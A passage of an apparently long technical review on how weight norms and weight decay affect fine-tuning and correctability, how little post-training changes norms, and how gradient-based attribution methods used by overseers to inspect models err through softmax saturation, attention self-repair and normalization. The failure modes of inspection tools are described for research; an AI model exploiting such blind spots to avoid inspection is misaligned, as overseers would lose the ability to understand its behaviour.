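They first added random noise to the weights of these small models. The noise had the same absolute size for every model, set by the spread of the initial weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. With longer pretraining, the base model improved quickly at first and slowly later, while its sensitivity to noise kept growing. As a result, perplexity after adding noise first fell and then rose. With more noise, the rise began after fewer pretraining tokens.

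Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. A lower learning rate reduces the damage but can stop the model from learning the new task. Springer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the learning rate that worked best on each new task. With enough pretraining, fine-tuning on math problems, Python code and two text classification tasks still worsened perplexity on web text. On two of the six tasks, the model also got worse at the new task itself.

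Their theory uses a network of two $d \times d$ matrices with no nonlinearity. The network learns to make the product $W_1W_2$ equal to a target matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$, and its loss is the squared Frobenius norm of the difference. When training starts from small weights, the network learns these singular values one at a time, largest first. Once it has learned $n$ of them, each matrix has singular values $\sqrt{\sigma_1}, \dots, \sqrt{\sigma_n}$. Adding independent noise of variance $\gamma^2$ to every entry of both matrices gives an expected loss of

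$$\sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2 \;+\; d\gamma^2\big(\|W_1\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2\big) \;+\; d^3\gamma^4.$$

The first term is what the network has not yet learned. The second comes from noise in one matrix that the other matrix amplifies, and it equals $2d\gamma^2(\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_n)$. Learning the $n$-th singular value therefore changes the noisy loss by $(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$.

If $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, then $2d\gamma^2 = 0.5$. Learning a singular value of 2 removes 4 from the loss and adds 1 through the noise, so the loss falls by 3. Learning a singular value of 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1, so the loss rises by 0.06. Without noise, learning the smaller value would still lower the loss, but with noise, the loss is lower if training stops before that value is learned.

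Fine-tuning works similarly in this model. When the new task needs the same singular directions with different strengths, fine-tuning moves the singular values that pretraining learned from their old values to their new ones, but leaves the unlearned ones at zero. Suppose the old task needs a strength of 1 in some direction and the new task needs 3. That direction adds 1 to the error on the old task if pretraining never learned it, but $(3-1)^2 = 4$ if pretraining learned it and fine-tuning overwrote it. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delays this increase in error, but also makes the model worse at the new task.

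### Weight decay and fine-tuned performance

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining weight decay instead of the amount of data. They trained models with the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 architectures from scratch, then fine-tuned them on six datasets of step-by-step reasoning, among other tasks. The table shows which of the tested decay values gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average reasoning performance after fine-tuning.

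| Architecture and parameters | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The best value for fine-tuned performance was above the usual 0.1 in every row. It was also above the best value for pretraining loss, except in the 4-billion-parameter model, for which Han and colleagues tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0. For that model and the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the best value for fine-tuned performance was 1.0, the largest tested, so the true optimum could be higher.

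The conflict between low pretraining loss and good performance after fine-tuning is clearest in the longest runs. At 140 tokens per parameter, the OLMo-2 model had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but both models with stronger decay did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. Stronger decay lowered accuracy on general benchmarks before fine-tuning, from 61% with 0.1 to 60% with 0.3 and 56% with 1.0. More plastic models also sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning.

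Weaker weight decay works better in the longer runs, probably because the total shrinkage over a run matters more than the shrinkage per step. For the OLMo-2 models, the product of peak learning rate, best decay for pretraining loss and number of steps is about 3.4 in the short runs and 4.0 in the long ones, although the decay values differ by a factor of six. This fits the earlier finding that the equilibrium's time scale should be a fixed fraction of the run. A developer training on thousands of tokens per parameter, as with OLMo-1B, should therefore not copy the decay of 1.0 from these short runs.

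### The safety-alignment test

For one of the fine-tuning tasks in the appendix, safety training, Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 examples of safe responses. They then gave the models 100 harmful prompts, and a separate model scored each response for harmfulness from 0 to 4. They report that models pretrained with a weight decay above 0.1 did better on this task too, though they show the scores only in graphs.

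This is the most direct evidence that pretraining settings affect how well developers can correct a model's behavior. The evidence is thin because it comes from one safety dataset, 100 prompts and models of at most 4 billion parameters. The test also measures only how well the models learned safe behavior, not how long that behavior survives further fine-tuning, and a model that quickly learns to refuse might also lose that behavior quickly.

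### Does the weight norm cause these effects?

Neither study isolates the weight norm as the cause. More pretraining changes what a model has learned as well as the size of its weights, and Springer and colleagues did not hold the norm fixed while varying the number of tokens. Han and colleagues changed only the weight decay, so they can attribute the improvement to decay. But decay sets both the equilibrium norm and the relative update, and it had other effects in their models. With stronger decay, a linear classifier could read the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from the activations. The product of the query and key matrices used fewer directions, about half as many at a decay of 1.0. The gap between validation and training loss also narrowed. Han and colleagues describe these as correlations that may explain the higher plasticity.

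Larger fine-tuning steps relative to the weights probably don't fully explain why models pretrained with stronger weight decay do better after fine-tuning. The equilibrium formula predicts that raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 makes weights $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times smaller, so an AdamW step at the same fine-tuning learning rate changes them by a 3.2 times larger fraction. If only this mattered, models with larger weights could catch up by using a higher fine-tuning learning rate. Han and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00006 on two datasets, along with several batch sizes and decay values. Even when each OLMo-2 model used its own best settings, those pretrained with stronger decay did better. The learning rates span a factor of six, which is more than the predicted 3.2-fold difference in relative step size.

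In Springer and colleagues' linear theory, the damage from noise is proportional to the sum of the squared weight norms. In a transformer, larger norms can instead reduce the damage. When a normalization layer directly follows a matrix, doubling the matrix halves the effect of noise of a fixed size. Growing norms therefore cannot explain the rising sensitivity of such weights, but shrinking norms could, and norms do shrink as the learning rate falls late in a run.

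A cleaner test would start from models that behave alike but have weights of different sizes. An and colleagues' models would be good candidates for fine-tuning, because their fixed norms differed by up to a factor of ten while their perplexities were almost the same. One could also multiply the matrices of a single trained model by some factor and divide the gains in front of them by the same factor, which leaves every output unchanged.

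### How little post-training changes the norm

The available measurements suggest that post-training mostly preserves the weight norms left by pretraining, so those norms may continue to matter beyond the start of fine-tuning.

*Muon-RT* (Das, Verma and Mishra, October 2026) reports one such measurement, from fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by self-distillation, the student-teacher method mentioned earlier with QK-Clip. The norms of the query and key weights changed by less than 0.05% with both AdamW and Muon. In the same experiments, the paper's own version of Muon raised accuracy on a tool-use task from 42.9% to 74.2%. The experiments covered one setting, with at most 252 steps and no weight decay, so they do not show that norms stay fixed in longer post-training.

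Weights can move substantially while their norm barely changes. A perpendicular movement adds only its square to the squared norm, so moving a matrix by 3% of its length changes its norm by 0.045%. Attention can also change more than one would expect from the norms. In the experiments of Das and colleagues, the largest logits of some heads grew by up to 13–20%, although the largest logit in the whole model barely changed.

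Reinforcement learning changes weight norms by similarly small amounts. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared the singular values of each matrix in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after more than 3,000 updates of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. The distance between the two lists of singular values was about 0.01% of the matrix's original norm. The Frobenius norm is the length of this list, treated as a vector, so it cannot have changed by more than that distance. In a second, 4-billion-parameter model, the distance averaged less than 0.002% over the first 190 updates.

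The singular values changed little mainly because the updates were small. A random change of the same size would have preserved them about as well, so these figures don't show that reinforcement learning specifically avoids changing them. In a 1,500-by-1,500 matrix, a small random change has 1,500 times as many components as there are singular values, and only about $1/\sqrt{1500} \approx 2.6\%$ of its norm goes into changing them. Zhu and colleagues measured about 3% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which implies that its weights moved by about 0.3% of their norm.

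*Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds weight changes of a similar size in two other models. After reinforcement learning, the average weight had changed by about 0.3% of its typical size, compared with 0.7% and 1.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the change during reinforcement learning may come early. *PRISM* (2026) followed two models for 960 steps and found that most of the change had accumulated within the first 200 to 400.

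### Supervised fine-tuning and the larger changes

Supervised fine-tuning can change singular values much more than reinforcement learning does. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Zhu and colleagues' study was first fine-tuned on answers from the far larger DeepSeek-R1. This moved its singular values 100 to 1,000 times as far, relative to the norm, as the reinforcement learning that followed. That is an extreme case. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) includes a fairer comparison, in which supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning brought copies of the same 14-billion-parameter model to similar math performance. Across the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning left the singular values nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning distorted them.

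*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) studied 12 sequences of post-training stages in models that included OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Llama 3. The cosine similarity between the singular values before and after each stage was always above 0.9999, even for supervised fine-tuning. This does not necessarily contradict the previous result, because cosine similarity ignores uniform rescaling, so doubling a matrix would still give a score of 1. A score of 0.9999 also allows a further non-uniform change of about 1.4% of the norm. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured the changes more directly in an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first attention layer, each singular value of the query, key and value matrices changed by at most about 0.005 during either supervised or reinforcement-learning fine-tuning.

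Qi and colleagues then tested whether these changes matter by removing the part of each weight update that strengthens or weakens the matrix's existing singular directions. In 24 of the 25 tested stages where post-training had improved math scores, the model without that part scored within 4.3 percentage points of the fully trained one. In the remaining stage, when the same 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from DeepSeek-R1, the score fell by 20.3 points. Without that part of the updates, this model kept reconsidering its answers and often didn't finish, using the word "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46.

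A model can also learn with its singular values frozen. Zhu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model and allowed only the singular directions to change, which keeps the Frobenius and spectral norms of each matrix constant. With AdamW, the model needed 260 updates to reach the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 400, and it ended 2.2 points higher. So, at least in reinforcement learning, developers can change a model's behavior substantially without changing the weight norms set in pretraining.

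### Same outputs, different training speed

Weight norms that persist through post-training can affect how fast the model learns. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng et al., 2026) proves a link between a weight matrix's largest singular value and the curvature of the loss, which limits the learning rate.

Consider a network that computes $W_3W_2W_1x$. If training changes both $W_1$ and $W_3$, the two changes together add the term $\Delta W_3\,W_2\,\Delta W_1\,x$ to the output. The more strongly $W_2$ stretches vectors, the more a change in one matrix alters the effect of a change in the other, and this interaction is a form of curvature. Rosati and colleagues show that parts of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) have this form in standard architectures, with a weight matrix $B$ between two other factors $A$ and $C$. In simplified form, the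 largest curvature is at least

$$\sigma(A)\;\sigma_1(B)\;\sigma(C)\;\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2,$$

where $\sigma_1(B)$ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, $\sigma(A)$ and $\sigma(C)$ are singular values of the other factors, and the cosines measure how well the directions of neighboring factors line up. If they line up poorly, the cosines are near zero and the bound says little. A large singular value can therefore raise the curvature but does not always do so.

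Higher curvature forces smaller steps. If the curvature is at most $L$ and the solution is a distance $D$ from the starting weights, gradient descent is guaranteed to bring the gradient below $\epsilon$ within $(LD)^2/\epsilon^2$ steps. On a convex loss, where every local minimum is a global minimum, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within $\epsilon$ of the minimum loss in about $\sqrt{2LD^2/\epsilon}$ steps. Raising $L$ tenfold multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by about 3.2. These worst-case bounds don't predict how long a particular run will take, but Rosati and colleagues also found that curvature and training time both rose in practical architectures as they increased the largest singular value.

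Two models with identical outputs can have different limits on the learning rate at which training is stable. Suppose a model with two weights computes $abx$ and should output $x$. The settings $a = b = 1$ and $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ are both correct for every input. With $x = 1$ and the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the largest curvature at these settings is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Gradient descent is therefore stable up to a learning rate of 1 for the first and about 0.02 for the second.

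This is consistent with the earlier result that small weights raise the curvature, because that result applies to matrices whose scale a normalization layer cancels. In the two-weight model, nothing cancels the scale of $a$, so it directly multiplies every change in $b$. Whether large weights make a model harder to retrain therefore depends on which scales normalization cancels, and we can't tell from the total weight norm alone.

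A model's normal behavior does not show how easily it can be retrained. Two models can give identical outputs on every test and still need very different learning rates and numbers of steps to learn the same correction. Han and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in ordinary pretraining, where models with similar loss performed differently after fine-tuning. To find out how correctable a model is, a developer has to run trial fine-tuning, with the learning rate tuned for each model, and check what the model learns and what it forgets.

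Rosati and colleagues studied this link as a way to make released models harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Slower training could keep users from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards, but it does not stop a knowledgeable adversary, and it would also slow a developer's own corrections.

Models can also behave similarly after retraining even when their weights have changed by very different amounts. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares a common reinforcement learning algorithm with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favor those that score well. The two methods reached similar accuracy when each trained a model on a single task. After the first task in a series of four, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far from their starting point as reinforcement learning had.

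## Gradient-based attribution in trained language models

Besides fine-tuning a model with gradients, researchers use them to work out which internal parts produced a particular answer.

The most direct way to find out how an activation affects a model's output is activation patching, which compares two prompts that differ in one detail. In Nanda's example from *Attribution Patching*, the clean prompt introduces John and Mary and ends just before naming the person John gives a bag to. GPT-2 Small completes it with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the clean run, and records how much a score changes, in this case the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

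Every replacement needs its own forward pass. Attribution patching estimates the result from a gradient instead:

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a$ is the component's activation in the run that the researcher alters, $a'$ is its value in the other run, and $M$ is the score. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every component's effect on $M$. Testing each attention head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, which makes it 30,000 times faster. Testing activations separately is even less practical in larger models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in *AtP* for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter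 model Chinchilla.

The method gives an overseer a shortlist of components that may drive a behavior. For example, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses a variant to locate the part of a model that makes it overstate its confidence in its answers. The shortlist covers only what differs between the two prompts. In Nanda's example, it can show which heads carry the repeated name, but not how the model recognizes that a name should come next, because both prompts require a name.

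The direction of the replacement also affects which heads patching identifies. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, patching clean activations into the corrupted run identifies both, since each is sufficient, but patching corrupted activations into the clean run identifies neither, since neither is necessary.

When the gradient overestimates a component's effect, a researcher can catch the error by checking the shortlist with exact patching, which takes only one extra forward pass for that component. Underestimated components never reach the shortlist, so the researcher has no reason to look at them again.

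### A saturated softmax

Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens whose logits differ by $z$. The token with the larger logit gets attention weight $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose derivative with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. At $z = 10$, the derivative is about 0.000045. If a patch reduces $z$ to 0, the gradient-based estimate of the drop in attention weight is $10 \times 0.000045 \approx 0.0005$. The weight actually drops from 0.99995 to 0.5, which is about 1,100 times the estimate.

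In the other direction, the estimate is too large. At a gap of zero the rate is 0.25, so opening a gap of 10 is estimated to raise the weight by 2.5, five times the true change. This overestimate puts the component on the shortlist, where exact patching can correct it.

A gradient can also vanish when the softmax is not saturated. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a case in which two tokens each get half the attention and carry the same information. Lowering one token's logit moves attention to the other, and the output stays the same. The gradient for each logit is therefore zero, although lowering both would change the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined, 65 to 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model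 and dataset.

Exact patching of one logit would also show no effect here, so the gradient correctly measures the effect of changing that logit alone. But with saturation, exact patching would reveal an effect that the gradient does not show.

### Normalization when one component changes

A normalization layer divides the residual stream by its size, so changing one component also rescales everything else in the stream. For example, a simplified layer that rescales the stream to length one turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). In this example, a head wrote the 4. The table shows what the normalized stream becomes without that head and what two kinds of estimate predict.

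| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| With the head | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Without the head, exact | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Without the head, gradient estimate | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Without the head, division factor held fixed | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The gradient estimate captures most of the rise in the first entry but only about a third of the fall in the second. Holding the division factor fixed gives the second entry exactly but misses the rise in the first.

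The gradient's error depends on how much of the stream the patch changes. If the head writes the same 4 into a stream whose other content has length 100, the second entry falls by 0.0400 and the gradient predicts 0.0399. A stream that grows with depth, as in GPT-2 XL, can therefore make estimates for a single small output more accurate. The error is worst when the patch replaces the whole stream. If the new vector is perpendicular to the old one and equally long, the gradient predicts that the new content is added but the old content remains. This fits Nanda's results on GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching worked well for the outputs of individual heads and badly for the whole residual stream.

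In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the error comes from normalization. They replaced the division in each LayerNorm with division by a constant, one layer at a time, while fine-tuning GPT-2 models to compensate. They then estimated each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the division factor held fixed. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 Small and zero in the version without normalization, because nothing nonlinear remains there between the head's output and the logits.

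However, on 480 prompts like the one about John and Mary, attribution patching's errors in the residual stream were about the same with and without normalization. Other nonlinearities must therefore be enough to cause errors of this size. The test covered only GPT-2 Small and whole-stream patches, which also greatly change the inputs to every later softmax and MLP.

### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching underestimates and found two main causes, one of which is saturation. To correct for saturation, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the replaced query or key, then use the gradient only from the attention weights onward. In the two-token example, this method uses the true change of 0.5 instead of 0.0005. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

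The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1 instead of 1. Kramár and colleagues compute another estimate for each layer with the gradient through that layer switched off, then average the absolute values. A component whose effects cancel will score high in some of these estimates.

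They tested the combined method, AtP\*, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how much computation each method needed to find and confirm the most important components. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that patched components individually, in blocks or in random subsets, and AtP\* found important components that plain attribution patching missed. In one test on the largest model, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another.

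AtP\* still treats everything after the attention weights as linear, including the MLPs, the normalization layers and all later attention. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random subsets of the components left off the shortlist, to put a statistical upper bound on the effect of any they missed. Their tests covered few prompts and compared rankings, so they do not show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

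### Integrated gradients and circuits

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, wanted to find circuits, the small sets of connections between components that account for a behavior. Testing every connection separately is even more expensive than testing every component. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average of $m$ gradients on the way from one input to the other:

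$$\hat\Delta = (a'-a)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x + \frac{k}{m}(x'-x)}.$$

According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts.

In the two-token example, averaging the rates at gaps of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 and multiplying by 10 gives 0.499, almost exactly the true change. In real circuits, though, moving between the embeddings changes every activation at once, so the gap may not close evenly, and a few samples can miss the short part of the path where the softmax output changes most. The points in between are also mixtures of word vectors that don't correspond to any actual text.

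Hanna and colleagues argue that a circuit should be judged by its faithfulness rather than its overlap with a known circuit. A circuit is faithful if the behavior survives when researchers disable all the connections outside it.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes the backward pass instead. It computes the softmax gradient as if the logits were half as large, which raises the estimate in the two-token example from 0.0005 to about 0.03. It also holds the division factors of the normalization layers fixed and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. The halving prevents double counting. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, removing the input changes their product by 180, but the gradient-based estimate is 360.

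The methods were compared on a public benchmark that measures how well circuits of various sizes preserve a model's performance on a task. Higher scores are better, and a circuit can score above one by leaving out parts of the model that make the right answer less likely.

| Method | Average over 11 model–task pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, name task |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Single gradient | 0.93 | 0.85 |
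| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 2.08 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.54 |

On the name task with a small Qwen model, exact patching of each connection scored 1.21 and GIM scored 2.02. An approximation can beat the exact test here because the benchmark disables many connections together, and GIM is designed to estimate such joint effects. GIM and EAP-IG performed about equally on a second measure, how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior.

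Edin and colleagues' own results only partly support the view, cited in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), that an easily saturated softmax is a major reason gradient attribution fails in language models. When they used GIM to score input tokens and removed one of its modifications at a time, the softmax change usually mattered least. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model answering yes-or-no questions, one measure of accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.68 without the softmax change, to 0.45 without the halving, and to 0.36 without the fixed division factors.

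### How large the errors are in 8- and 9-billion-parameter models

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured errors in effect sizes, which Kramár and colleagues had left open. They used exact patching to find the five components with the largest effects, then calculated the average error of each method's estimates as a percentage of the range of true effects.

Their own repair adds the next term of the Taylor series:

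$$\hat\Delta = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $\delta = a' - a$, $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The extra term requires one more backward pass. It can also be computed in several small steps along the path from $a$ to $a'$.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
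| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing numbers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction removed most of the error on the name task but less than a tenth on factual recall, where the remaining error was about half the range of the true effects. In the factual tests, Zhang and Wang replaced one token of the prompt with a random one, a cruder change than swapping two names. They did not measure separately how much of the remaining error comes from the softmax, normalization and the MLPs.

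GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks here, although it had scored best on the circuit benchmark. This test patches one component at a time, whereas GIM is meant for joint changes. An overseer therefore has to decide whether to measure the effect of changing one component or several together before choosing a method.

Integrated gradients did about as well as the five-step correction on the smaller models. Zhang and Wang did not run them on the larger models because applying them to each head separately would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task at 8 billion parameters.

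The two-token example shows why a single correction can fail. At a gap of 10, the softmax is nearly flat and has very little curvature, so the correction only raises the estimate from 0.0005 to 0.003. Five steps give 0.45 because the later steps reach the region where the softmax is steeper.

Zhang and Wang also use the correction to flag unreliable estimates. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, and they flag estimates that score above 0.3. The estimate in the example scores 5, and a single correction cannot repair it. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. In GPT-2, it flagged a head whose effect attribution patching had underestimated 4.4-fold. Attribution patching ranked that head 27th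 and the correction moved it up to 12th, while its true effect ranked 7th.

The score could still miss an effect if the function is completely flat around the starting point, because the gradient there is near zero. Exact patching is the only check in that case, but it takes so much compute that few error measurements exist for larger models.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid these approximation errors by holding fixed the nonlinearities that cause them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often have a recognizable meaning. For each prompt, they kept the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values from the forward pass.

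With these fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is linear. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of $t$'s input with respect to it. A derivative is exact for changes of any size in a linear system, so neither saturation nor normalization distorts $A_{s\to t}$.

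The attributions are exact for the substitute model, not necessarily for the original. In an 18-layer model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that restore the original output on the prompt being studied, but the two models may still reach that output by different mechanisms. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the effects with those predicted by the graph. The effects usually matched qualitatively, with some deviations.

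Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph also can't show why a head attended to a token. In the two-token example, it would assign the queries and keys no influence on the attention weight. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, acknowledge that this makes the graphs useless for many prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show why the model had picked that letter.

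Their extension splits each attention logit into contributions from pairs of features. If the stream at the query position is the sum of vectors $u_m$ and the stream at the key position is the sum of vectors $v_n$, then, apart from the usual scaling,

$$q\cdot k = \sum_{m,n} u_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,v_n.$$

For the multiple-choice question, the largest terms involved "correct answer" features at the key position. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer.

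This explains the logit but not the attention weight, which also depends on the other tokens' logits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this dependence by applying integrated gradients to a single attention weight. The method starts from uniform attention, scales the logits up to their actual values in 64 steps, and adds up each contribution's effect along the way. The result depends on the chosen path, and the method explains only one attention weight at a time.

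Compensation between heads also remains a problem. In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to change the model's behavior. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many.

### Whether weight growth makes attribution worse

Some changes in weight norm cannot affect attribution patching. If the embeddings and the output of every block double in size, later normalization layers cancel the change, so the gradient with respect to each output halves. The difference $a'-a$ doubles, so the attribution score stays the same.

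If a model does not normalize its queries and keys, growth in the query and key matrices can widen the gaps between attention logits. Doubling both matrices could turn a gap of 2.5 into a gap of 10. The gradient estimate of the effect of closing the gap would then fall from 41% of the true change to 0.1%. Kimi K2's clipping and QK-norm both stabilize training but still allow gaps this large.

The idea that growing weights threaten inspection tools is an inference, because nobody appears to have shown that a drift in weight norms alone makes an inspection tool fail. The studies above measured errors in finished models whose weights differed in many ways besides norm. A direct test would compare attribution patching with exact patching at successive checkpoints of one training run and record the attention logits at each checkpoint. It would also need to account for changes in what the attention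 heads do.

### Comparing gradient norms

Developers also monitor the gradient norm during training to detect problems. The raw value is useful for this over short periods because the weights hardly change size within a few dozen steps. When Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuning runs failed, the gradient norm usually either climbed over several steps or exploded in one.

Comparing gradient norms across layers or distant checkpoints is less reliable, because scaling up scale-invariant weights shrinks their gradient by the same factor. Suppose one matrix has a norm of 10 and a gradient norm of 0.3, while another has a norm of 100 and a gradient norm of 0.03. Changing either matrix by 1% in its steepest direction changes the loss by about 0.03, so the second matrix's smaller gradient doesn't mean that its layer has almost stopped learning.

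This suggests comparing the product of the two norms,

$$\|W\|_F\,\|\nabla_W L\|_F,$$

which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small relative change in the matrix. The product stays the same when a developer multiplies a scale-invariant matrix by any factor, or multiplies a matrix by a factor and divides the gains in front of it by the same factor. For activations, the corresponding measure is the activation norm times the norm of its gradient.

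Dividing the gradient norm by the weight norm makes the comparison worse, because doubling scale-invariant weights cuts this ratio to a quarter. The ratio is useful for checking whether a layer has reached Defazio's predicted equilibrium, but not for judging how much the layer matters. Summing the entrywise products of weights and gradients does not work either, because the sum is always zero for scale-invariant weights, whose gradient is perpendicular to them.

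A developer needs the relative update to see how fast a layer is changing, since AdamW and Muon discard most of the information about the gradient's size. Both measures should be taken with the same batch size and texts at every checkpoint, because a gradient from a small batch contains more noise and is usually larger.

Neither measure accounts for saturation. A query matrix can have a small gradient relative to its size because the head does not affect the answer, or because the head's softmax is saturated and a larger change to the matrix would affect the answer a lot. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to make the larger change and run the model again.
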